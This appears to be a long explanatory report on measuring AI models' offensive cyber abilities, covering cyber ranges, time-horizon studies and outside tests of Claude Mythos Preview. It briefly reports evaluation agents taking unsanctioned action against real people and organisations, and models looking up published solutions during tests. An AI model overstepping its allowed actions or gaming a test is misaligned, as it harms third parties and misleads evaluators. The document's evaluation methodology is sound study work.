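AISI reported that both Astra models succeeded in "every completed run", though GPT-6 Astra took much longer, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. This excludes one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 attempts, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that attempt as a failure would change little, lowering the bottom of the 95% interval for its success rate from 74% to 65%.

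Leaving out unfinished attempts can matter more in other tests. A model that attacks a network may crash it, and a tester who drops every crashed attempt could be leaving out failures the model caused. AISI attributed the lost attempt to an unrelated problem, which is a good reason to exclude it. Mathur does not say how many attempts the older GPT-5.6 Sol made without succeeding.

A more serious fault, in a router, let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Diario TI reports that AISI had missed the fault in its own review.

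The models didn't have to break in from outside, but once they could reach the internal servers, they consistently took control of the research section without human help or credentials. This finding is still important because many real attacks reach a similar position through a stolen laptop or a careless employee. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the extra access wasn't enough to solve the range. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

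Other conditions may have made the attack easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no security team was watching it. The models also only had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

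On the other hand, the models might have achieved more with a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance. Engadget reports that AISI therefore regards the results as the minimum the models can do. That is reasonable for the network AISI ran, but it doesn't follow for the more secure one AISI had meant to build, where the models might have done worse.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

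### What one person can check

A researcher working alone can find many faults before drawing any conclusions from a model's score. Most of these checks come from Zhu and colleagues' list:

- Write a script that carries out the intended solution. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken.
- Run an agent that does nothing and another that submits nonsense. If either passes, the grader is too lenient.
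- Turn off the internet unless the task needs it, and keep the answers and grading software where the model can't reach them.
- Reset every machine between attempts, so that one attempt can't leave an answer behind for the next.
- Look for odd results in a small trial. An easy task that every model fails may be impossible, and a hard task that weak models solve may have a shortcut.

Turning off internet access also protects other people. AISI has disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

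A script that carries out the intended solution proves that a task is solvable, but it doesn't rule out an easier way to solve it. A range like Zero Energy has no intended solution and therefore no such script, so the tester depends even more on reading the transcripts.

The hardest tasks usually have few enough successes for one person to read them all, and those successes tend to support the most important claims. For the other successes, a random sample gives a rough upper limit on the share that are false. If 30 randomly chosen successes all prove genuine, up to about 10% of the group they came from could still be false. Failures need sampling too, especially those where the model seemed close to the goal, because a broken grader may have rejected correct work.

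An automated monitor can cover far more transcripts than a person. AISI has released two free tools for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. A researcher who uses a language model as the monitor should first test it on transcripts they have already labelled, including some that looked innocent at first.

### What needs a second reader

Some decisions require judgement, such as whether an action broke the rules or an unexpected route was a clever solution. The person who wrote the task is badly placed to make these decisions alone, because they know what they intended the rules to mean and may want the result to stand. A second person should label a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the first person's labels.

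Suppose two people each read 50 transcripts, and each finds cheating in six. They agree on four of those cases and on 42 transcripts with no cheating, so they agree on 46 out of 50, or 92%. This sounds excellent, but cheating is rare, and two people who each labelled six transcripts at random would agree about 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, it is

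(p − c)/(1 − c)

Here kappa is about 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The readers should discuss the four transcripts they disagreed on, clarify the rule and then label a new sample.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how much cheating both readers missed. The second reader found four of the first reader's six cases, or two-thirds. If the second reader found the same share of all cheating, their six cases are two-thirds of a total of about nine. Together the readers found eight, so they probably missed about one. The true number could be higher, because both are likely to miss well-hidden cheating.

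## A worked example: one researcher's study, later repeated by a team

In July 2025 Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, published time horizons for hacking that he had measured alone and at his own expense. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which he called a "rough research note", used the method METR had developed for software tasks. Nine months later, a team he had founded repeated the work with more money and better data. The team measured horizons about ten times longer than his results predicted, but its long-run trend was about half as fast as his.

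### Five task sets, one attempt each

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks of very different lengths, because if a model fails or solves every task, the results don't show where its limit lies. Peters therefore combined four existing task sets with CyBashBench, a set of very short tasks he wrote himself.

| Task set | Tasks | What the model had to do | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
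| CyBashBench | 200 | Write or complete a short command for security work | Peters timed some and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash | 162 | Turn a plain-English request into a command | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | Solve beginners' puzzles | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | Solve puzzles from a university contest | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | Solve puzzles from international contests | Time taken by the first team to solve each |

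Only the 40 Cybench tasks, 7% of the total, had times from real competitors. Peters asked the makers of the puzzle sets for more data but got no reply.

He gave each of nine models one attempt per task. On the puzzles, a simple scaffold allowed 15 tool calls for InterCode and 25 for the other two sets, after which the attempt counted as a failure. A program checked the flags. For the 362 command-writing tasks, OpenAI's small model o4-mini judged whether the model's answer would do the same thing as the reference command.

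GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models, could only continue text. Peters gave them worked examples for the command tasks and entered a score of zero for all 190 puzzles. The zeros were probably fair, but the early part of his trend therefore depends entirely on tasks lasting seconds or a few minutes.

### From task results to a time horizon

The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing students who sat different exams. It models the chance of success as

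P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty and a is how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. METR's idea was to let human time stand for difficulty. If β is the base-2 logarithm of the time in minutes, it rises by 1 whenever a task becomes twice as long. The tester then knows β for every task and whether the model succeeded, and a logistic regression finds the values of θ and a that fit those results best.

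When β equals θ, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 50% horizon is therefore the task length whose logarithm is θ, or 2^θ minutes. For a six-minute horizon, θ is about 2.58. The horizon at any other success rate q is

T(q) = T(50%) × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/a)

Suppose a is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of six minutes then has an 80% horizon of 1.2 minutes, and its chance of solving a one-hour task is about 12%. So a model with a six-minute horizon can fail some shorter tasks and solve some longer ones.

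An error in the scores also distorts the horizon more when a is small. Near the 50% point, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about a/4, or 15 percentage points when a is 0.6. At that value, a setup that lowers the model's success rate by five points shortens its horizon by about a fifth. If a is 0.2, the same drop halves the horizon.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time is still correct. If the errors are larger for short tasks than for long ones, the doubling time is wrong as well.

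The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Peters's result of six minutes is in that flat range. If hacking tasks behave like METR's software tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian did not test, a small change in the scores could have changed that result a lot.

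### Peters's findings and his doubts

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software. The horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. An exponential curve closely fitted the seven models in this trend (R² = 0.94). To Peters's surprise, o4-mini did slightly better than two larger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

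Peters was frank about the study's weaknesses. He wasn't a security professional, and he relied more on AI for the time estimates as the tasks grew longer. Many of the tasks were almost certainly in the models' training data, and he cited research in which such contamination raised scores by up to 14 points. The caps on tool calls might have limited the models' performance, results from a single attempt depended heavily on luck, and the AI judge could make mistakes.

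Of these faults, contamination makes a horizon too long, while tight caps and underestimated human times make it too short. A reader in July 2025 could see that the six-minute estimate was uncertain but couldn't tell from the study whether the true figure was higher or lower.

Peters had fixed other faults before publishing. Some of the existing tasks were impossible to solve, and his own test software had many configuration errors. Several times he caught models searching the web for published solutions, so he restricted their network access. He wanted to include GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini and Claude, but their developers had withdrawn them.

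### The repeat by Lyptus Research

Late in 2025, Peters and Jack Payne, a machine-learning engineer, published a plan to correct the main faults. They intended to make three to five attempts at each task and pay a security expert for time estimates. They also intended to add tasks based on real software flaws, because all the longer tasks in the first study were contest puzzles.

Peters's new group, Lyptus Research, published the result, *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, in April 2026. It used 291 tasks from seven sets (the original five plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym), and ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists 15 models, from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. In the grant proposal *Evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons*, Peters says the work cost about $70,000, mostly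 for salaries, with about $10,000 for running the models and another $10,000 for the professionals.

With 2 million tokens per attempt, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, within the four-to-seven-month range AISI found with its own tasks.

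The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. That figure is less certain than the 3.1 hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus report, the team reran only the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore got a second chance as well as a larger token budget, and a second chance raises scores by itself.

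The summary also gives the longest task as 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure comes from extending the curve beyond the data. That figure is good evidence that the model could solve most of the longest tasks, but not that it would succeed half the time at a 10.5-hour task.

### Why the horizons were ten times longer

If Peters had been right that the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes (6 × 2^(8/5)) by February 2026. Lyptus measured 186 to 192 minutes for models released that month.

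Faster progress can't explain most of the gap. Growing from six minutes to 186 in eight months takes five doublings, one every 1.6 months, and no published estimate for hacking is close to that fast. Running Lyptus's recent trend back eight months from 186 minutes gives about 70 minutes for mid-2025. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because the two newest models lie above the trend line. But even half that, 35 minutes, would be almost six times Peters's figure, so most of the gap seems to have existed when he published.

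Comparing the two studies' horizons for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies included, would be a better check. Clark and The Decoder give horizons only for the newest models and GPT-2, so the 70-minute figure is inferred from the trend, not measured on either model.

The human times are probably the largest cause. When Peters posted his study on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the first team to solve a contest puzzle is much faster than a typical expert. Peters agreed and added that he had also used those times to guide his estimates for the other puzzles. The table compares his times with those *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives for Lyptus.

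| Task set | Peters | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Some of the change may come from the choice of tasks, since Lyptus used about half as many as Peters. But the longest tasks in both NL2Bash and InterCode became more than four times as long. If tasks near the old six-minute horizon changed by a similar factor, the predicted 18 minutes would become about 75, leaving a gap of about two and a half times.

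The larger budget could explain much of the rest. A cap of 25 tool calls is low for a puzzle that takes an expert hours, whereas 2 million tokens usually allow many more steps. The models of early 2025 probably gained less from extra tokens than GPT-5.3 Codex did, because they tended to lose track of long attempts. The two new task sets may also have changed the result, though it isn't clear in which direction. Repeated attempts are an unlikely cause, because they make a horizon estimate more precise but not systematically longer.

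Peters published his logs and Lyptus its data, so anyone could measure the effect of the human times without running a model, by refitting Peters's results with Lyptus's times on the tasks that the studies share. Measuring the effect of the budget would require running o3 on the same tasks twice, once with Peters's caps and once with 2 million tokens.

Peters had suggested that models might be worse at hacking than at programming, because one wrong step can ruin an attack and the model gets little feedback. That may still be true, but his evidence was the tenfold gap between his six minutes and METR's hour, and the repeat suggests that his measurements produced much of that gap.

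### Whether the doubling time held up

Peters's doubling time of five months and Lyptus's of 5.7 months cover different periods, so their similarity doesn't show that the result was replicated. Peters's trend started in 2019, and Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since then. The last column of the table shows how much each doubling time would multiply a horizon in a year.

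| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, April 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

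Most of the disagreement over the long-run trend seems to concern the oldest models. Extrapolating back from a six-minute horizon, with one doubling every five months, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far below the shortest task in either study. Lyptus put it at about 30 seconds. The two studies therefore differ by a factor of roughly 900 for 2019 but at most 12 for 2025, and the line between Peters's two points is much steeper.

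The new human times explain part of the difference, because they lengthened the short tasks more than the long ones. Peters's tasks ran from one second to 25 hours, or about 16.5 doublings, and Lyptus's from five seconds to 6.8 hours, or about 12.3. Compressing the scale evenly by that much would lengthen a five-month doubling time to 6.7 months, still well short of 9.8. The rest may come from how Peters and Lyptus handled old models that failed almost every task, whose horizons depend on extending a curve beyond the data.

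AISI's series is a more independent check, since it uses AISI's own tasks, time estimates and scaffold. It also shows how unstable an estimated doubling time can be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 in the space of three months, and that later models beat the projections again. With so few leading models, one or two new ones can change the slope considerably.

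Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. If success falls equally steeply with task length for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. AISI's November estimate, which was the same at both success rates, fits this.

In all three series, the horizon has recently doubled about every five or six months. The series use METR's method and many of the same models, so any error in the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty would affect all three. Peters's figure of five months fits the period after 2024 well, but the repeat study did not support his claim about 2019 to 2025.

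AISI's figures also support the longer horizons that Lyptus found. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so this implies a 50% horizon of more than 16 minutes. Peters's trend would have predicted about ten minutes for a leading model that month. The tasks differed, and AISI's human times are partly estimates too, but AISI and Lyptus, using separate tasks, both found that six minutes was too low.

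### The surprising lead of o4-mini

Nobody seems to have retested the ranking that surprised Peters. Clark's list of the models in the Lyptus study includes o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not o4-mini.

Peters read the logs, found no obvious faults and concluded that the lead was most likely luck, because o4-mini had solved only a few more tasks than the others. He proposed five attempts per model on a larger set of tasks that take people at least an hour. A LessWrong reader was less surprised and argued that o4-mini matched or beat o3 on most science and mathematics tests.

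A third possibility, which Peters didn't list, is that o4-mini gained a small lead by accepting its own mistakes slightly more often than other models' mistakes. It was the judge for the command-writing tasks, so on 362 of the 552 tasks it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Peters could have tested this for very little money by having a second judge grade a sample of the answers with the models' names hidden.

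The new study's top two models are just as hard to rank. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.3 Codex by six minutes in three hours, which is far too little to show which is better at hacking.

### How independent the repeat was

Payne led the extension, built the test software and managed the study of human experts, according to Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*. But Peters, the original researcher, supervised him, and the two studies share a method and five task sets, one of which Peters wrote. The extension was therefore not an outside replication.

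The shared authorship matters more for the results that agree than for those that don't. If Peters had misunderstood something about the method, the same mistake could easily have appeared in both studies and made them agree. But shared authorship can't explain why the new horizons were ten times longer, and Peters had no obvious reason to want his earlier figure overturned. So the correction to the six-minute figure is quite credible, while the similar recent doubling time needed support from AISI's separate series.

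The human times aren't fully settled either. *Think Fast* (2026), a later study that reused CyBashBench, counts 127 tasks and reports that only 36 have measured times from the professionals. The other 91 still rely on estimates, though measured times now guide those estimates.

Joel Becker of METR reviewed the Lyptus study in comments on its funding page. He judged the time estimates reasonable and thought the work compared favourably with AISI's. His praise isn't neutral, because he had directed $73,000 in grants to Peters and the study builds on METR's method. He also expected the newest models to saturate all the tasks, and this criticism is more informative than his praise. Peters agreed that this would happen at higher token budgets and said his group lacked the hacking expertise to build harder tasks. Peters also warned that such scores can overstate what models could do against a defended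 network.

### Few tasks and many attempts

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran o3 many times on a single flaw that he already knew about in the kernel (the core of an operating system), instead of giving a model one attempt at each of hundreds of tasks.

A test like this can find a rare ability that Peters's single attempts would usually miss. But results from one flaw can't establish a time horizon or a trend, and the flaw may be unusually easy or hard for models. A tester who knows where the flaw is must decide how much of the surrounding code to show the model, and a narrow selection gives away part of the answer. Someone searching for an unknown flaw would have to look through far more code and check many false reports.

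Heelan's next study, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), was broader but still small. Heelan reports that models built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. That difference is too small to rank the models, but a single working exploit proves that a model can write one. Heelan published his code so that others could check the results.

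He concludes from this that people should prepare for a time when the number of tokens an attacker can process matters more than the number of hackers they employ. He presents this as a precaution, not a certainty. The exploits are direct evidence for the part of the forecast about writing exploits. The forecast also covers breaking into networks and staying there undisturbed, and those abilities have to be tested in other ways, such as on cyber ranges.

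## Judge a replication: the outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Peters's study had one main claim, and one team repeated the work. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it made several claims, and outside groups tested different parts of them. Some press reports took the results as confirmation and others as a debunking. Matching each result to the claim it tested resolves most of the conflict.

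### Four claims in one announcement

Anthropic's first claim was that in a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many separate runs then searched one file each, and a final run filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen lesser findings.

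The second claim was that Mythos Preview, given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, built working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

The third claim was that the model can take over simulated company networks if they are small and weakly defended. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* attributes this claim to both Anthropic's internal tests and AISI's tests. The fourth claim was that Anthropic was ahead. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it would be six to 18 months before another company released a model with similar cyber abilities.

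Outsiders could check very little of the first claim at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of their documents. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but it doesn't show how many of the other findings were real.

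Anthropic also hired security experts to review 198 reports, and the experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its highest-severity findings for review first, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands that nobody had reviewed.

### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication of the Firefox result would run Mythos Preview on the same flaws with the same scaffold. None of the outside tests described here did that. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that most researchers had no access to the model and could use only public models. The few outsiders with access used their own tasks, so their tests are conceptual replications.

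A successful conceptual replication can be more convincing than a direct one, because a quirk in the developer's tasks can't explain both results. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be weaker than the developer claimed, the new tasks may be harder, or the new scaffold may be worse.

Two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc, tried other models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes, and The Decoder called both companies' work replication. Their results bear on the fourth claim, that other models couldn't do what Mythos Preview did. They can't show how capable Mythos Preview is, because neither company ran it.

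Half of the Firefox comparison can be replicated directly, because Opus 4.6 is on public sale. The jump from 2 to 181 looks so large partly because Opus 4.6 scored so low, and a poor setup could have held it back. Someone with approved access could test this by rerunning Opus 4.6 with a better scaffold, without using Mythos Preview.

### AISI's tests of network attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and tested the network claim on its own ranges. It published the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

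The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure gives no information about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. This supports the third claim, with the limits The Decoder attached to it. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms on these undefended ranges, so the result can't be extended to well-defended networks.

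In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says Anthropic gave this checkpoint to its partners. The figures most people saw in April therefore describe an earlier version, probably weaker than the one the partners were using.

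The completed attacks alone are only moderate evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the older one also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, it completed 3 of 20 attempts in total and the newer one completed 9 of 20, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

### Figures that changed between posts

The new checkpoint explains why 3 of 10 became 6 of 10. Two other changes are harder to explain.

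Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks fell from 73% to 68.6% when AISI published its GPT-5.5 results, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That article still lists Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10, so both percentages seem to describe the older checkpoint. AISI's May post doesn't mention the change in score.

The article gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. These scores and Mythos Preview's all correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which would be five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI used the same number of attempts in April, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72. Regrading, a rerun or a change of tasks could each explain a difference of five successes.

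On the same assumption, GPT-5.5 had 75 successes, three more than Mythos Preview. That difference is within AISI's margin of error and is almost no evidence of which model is better, though Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on such tasks.

The other change is that GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones rose from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10. AISI's May post doesn't explain this either. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder calls the model in the chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, although AISI's own text says only GPT-5.5. Or AISI may have made ten new attempts and seen one more success by luck. A difference of one attempt in ten is too small to need a special explanation, but a tester who replaces a published figure should still say why.

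### Small models that were shown the flaw

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he extracted the function containing a serious flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. He added some context and asked eight smaller models to assess the function in a single reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

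The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem and a second worked out most of it. Another, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as sound.

A model that called every function vulnerable would also contribute to a score of eight out of eight. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The six models with complete results found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

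False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. A scan of 10,000 functions would find all ten flaws and raise 6,660 false alarms. The false alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which look almost the same as the flawed ones. But even a rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms along with the ten flaws.

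### The right file, but not the right lines

Vidoc Security, which sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws, came closer to a real search. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent and gave each model three attempts at each of five showcased cases. A result counted as exact if the model identified the same underlying flaw as Mythos Preview.

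| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Exact in 3 of 3 | Exact in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Exact in 3 of 3 | None in 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | Exact in 3 of 3 | Exact in 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

The title claims more than these results support, since Opus 4.6 fully reproduced three of the five cases and GPT-5.4 fully reproduced two. Vidoc also did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit, the more difficult part of Anthropic's example.

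Vidoc's published prompts told the model which lines to examine, but Vidoc says the model under test had chosen those lines itself. The model first divided the file into 42 sections, and a separate agent then examined each one. The FreeBSD flaw was in section 30. This answers the objection that the lines were hand-picked, but Vidoc still started from a file it knew was flawed. Its results also don't include the number of false alarms in the other 41 sections, so they can't show how much checking a user would have to do.

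Vidoc doesn't report whether its agents had internet access either, and the flaws were already public. GPT-5.4's three failures on the widely reported OpenBSD flaw suggest that it, at least, wasn't looking up the answers.

### Being shown a flaw and searching for one

Critics soon pointed out that these tests differed from what Anthropic had claimed. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared Anthropic's claim to finding a needle in a haystack, and the tests to telling a needle from a single straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that AISLE's models had received hints about what to look for.

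Fort had acknowledged both limits in his original post and called his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. He replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search before it calls the model, so the model sees a short piece of code in real use too. Anthropic's own scaffold assigned each run a single file, which partly supports him. But when the flaw's location is unknown, a scaffold must also send the model many functions with no flaw, and most of the models Fort tested did badly on the one such function they saw.

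Fort accepts this and concludes that the system around the model, which has to catch such errors, matters more than the model itself. That may well be right, but his company offers such a system.

AISLE later ran small models over a whole codebase. According to its *System Over Model*, scanning and sorting took about a minute per file, and a laptop handling 100 files in parallel could get through a thousand in ten minutes. This answers the objection that small models can't practically cover so much code. The share of the models' reports that turn out to be real matters more.

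Newly discovered flaws are better evidence of the ability to search, because nobody can supply the location in advance. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, after the showcased ones had been patched. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't the only company finding such flaws. It doesn't show that small models can find them unaided, since AISLE's system also contains the company's own expertise. The counts are also small, and Fort notes that either company may have had findings it couldn't yet publish.

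*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), an academic project, turned six flaws linked to Mythos Preview into a repeatable test with one fixed scaffold, so differences between scaffolds can't affect its results. Such differences could affect comparisons between either company's study and Anthropic's.

AISLE and Vidoc showed that unrestricted models could also recognise the showcased flaws. They did not test whether a cheap model would have found those flaws in millions of lines of code or could have turned them into working attacks.

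### How much better the model is at searching

Anthropic ran the closest thing to a fair comparison of how well the models find weak points. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so in ten. So even on Anthropic's own figures, the new model's advantage was much smaller in finding weak points than in exploiting them.

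One outside result comes from the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and that the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went beyond earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. Curl may also have had very few flaws left, in which case the test couldn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

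Epoch also counted high-severity and critical flaws published by 21 organisations. The counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. To tell whether the increase came from the new model or the extra computing, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget.

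### XBOW's assessment

Anthropic invited the penetration-testing company XBOW to assess the model before its public announcement. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test by ten XBOW experts. XBOW's main benchmark uses open-source web applications with known flaws, and a model passes a case only if it demonstrates a working attack within 80 actions. The test therefore gives evidence about both finding and exploiting flaws. It is a conceptual replication because XBOW used its own tasks and software.

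Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. The 42% figure means that Mythos Preview missed about 12 flaws for every 20 that Opus 4.6 missed.

XBOW preferred to compare models by their odds of success, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In its chart, as The Decoder describes it, Mythos Preview has odds of about 11 and GPT-5.5 about 7.5, which correspond to success rates of roughly 92% and 88%. Odds make differences near the top of the scale clearer, but a reader could easily think the gap is much larger than four points.

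The rest of XBOW's assessment was mixed. When asked whether a script was safe to run, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. Mythos Preview also tended to follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. XBOW estimated that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better value than using Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model.

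XBOW sells tests of live websites, so its finding that access to the live site mattered more than access to the source code suits its business. Its praise for Mythos Preview is easier to believe, partly because the same report criticises the model's judgement and price.

### ExploitGym by type of software

*ExploitGym* is the largest test of the claim about exploits. In its May version, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws within two hours each, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.6. This is a conceptual replication, but Anthropic ran its own models, so the Mythos Preview result is developer-run.

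| Type of software | Flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| Browser engine | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |

The rise from 15 to 157 is far too large to be chance and supports Anthropic's second claim. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less uniform. GPT-5.5 had nearly twice as many successes on the Linux kernel, although Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview consistently outperformed every other model. There were so few kernel successes that this difference could be luck. GPT-5.5's overall deficit of 37 probably isn't luck, although each model ran in its own maker's coding tool. GPT-5.5 also stopped sooner, after an average of 70 minutes compared with 102 for Mythos Preview, so prompting it to continue might have narrowed the gap.

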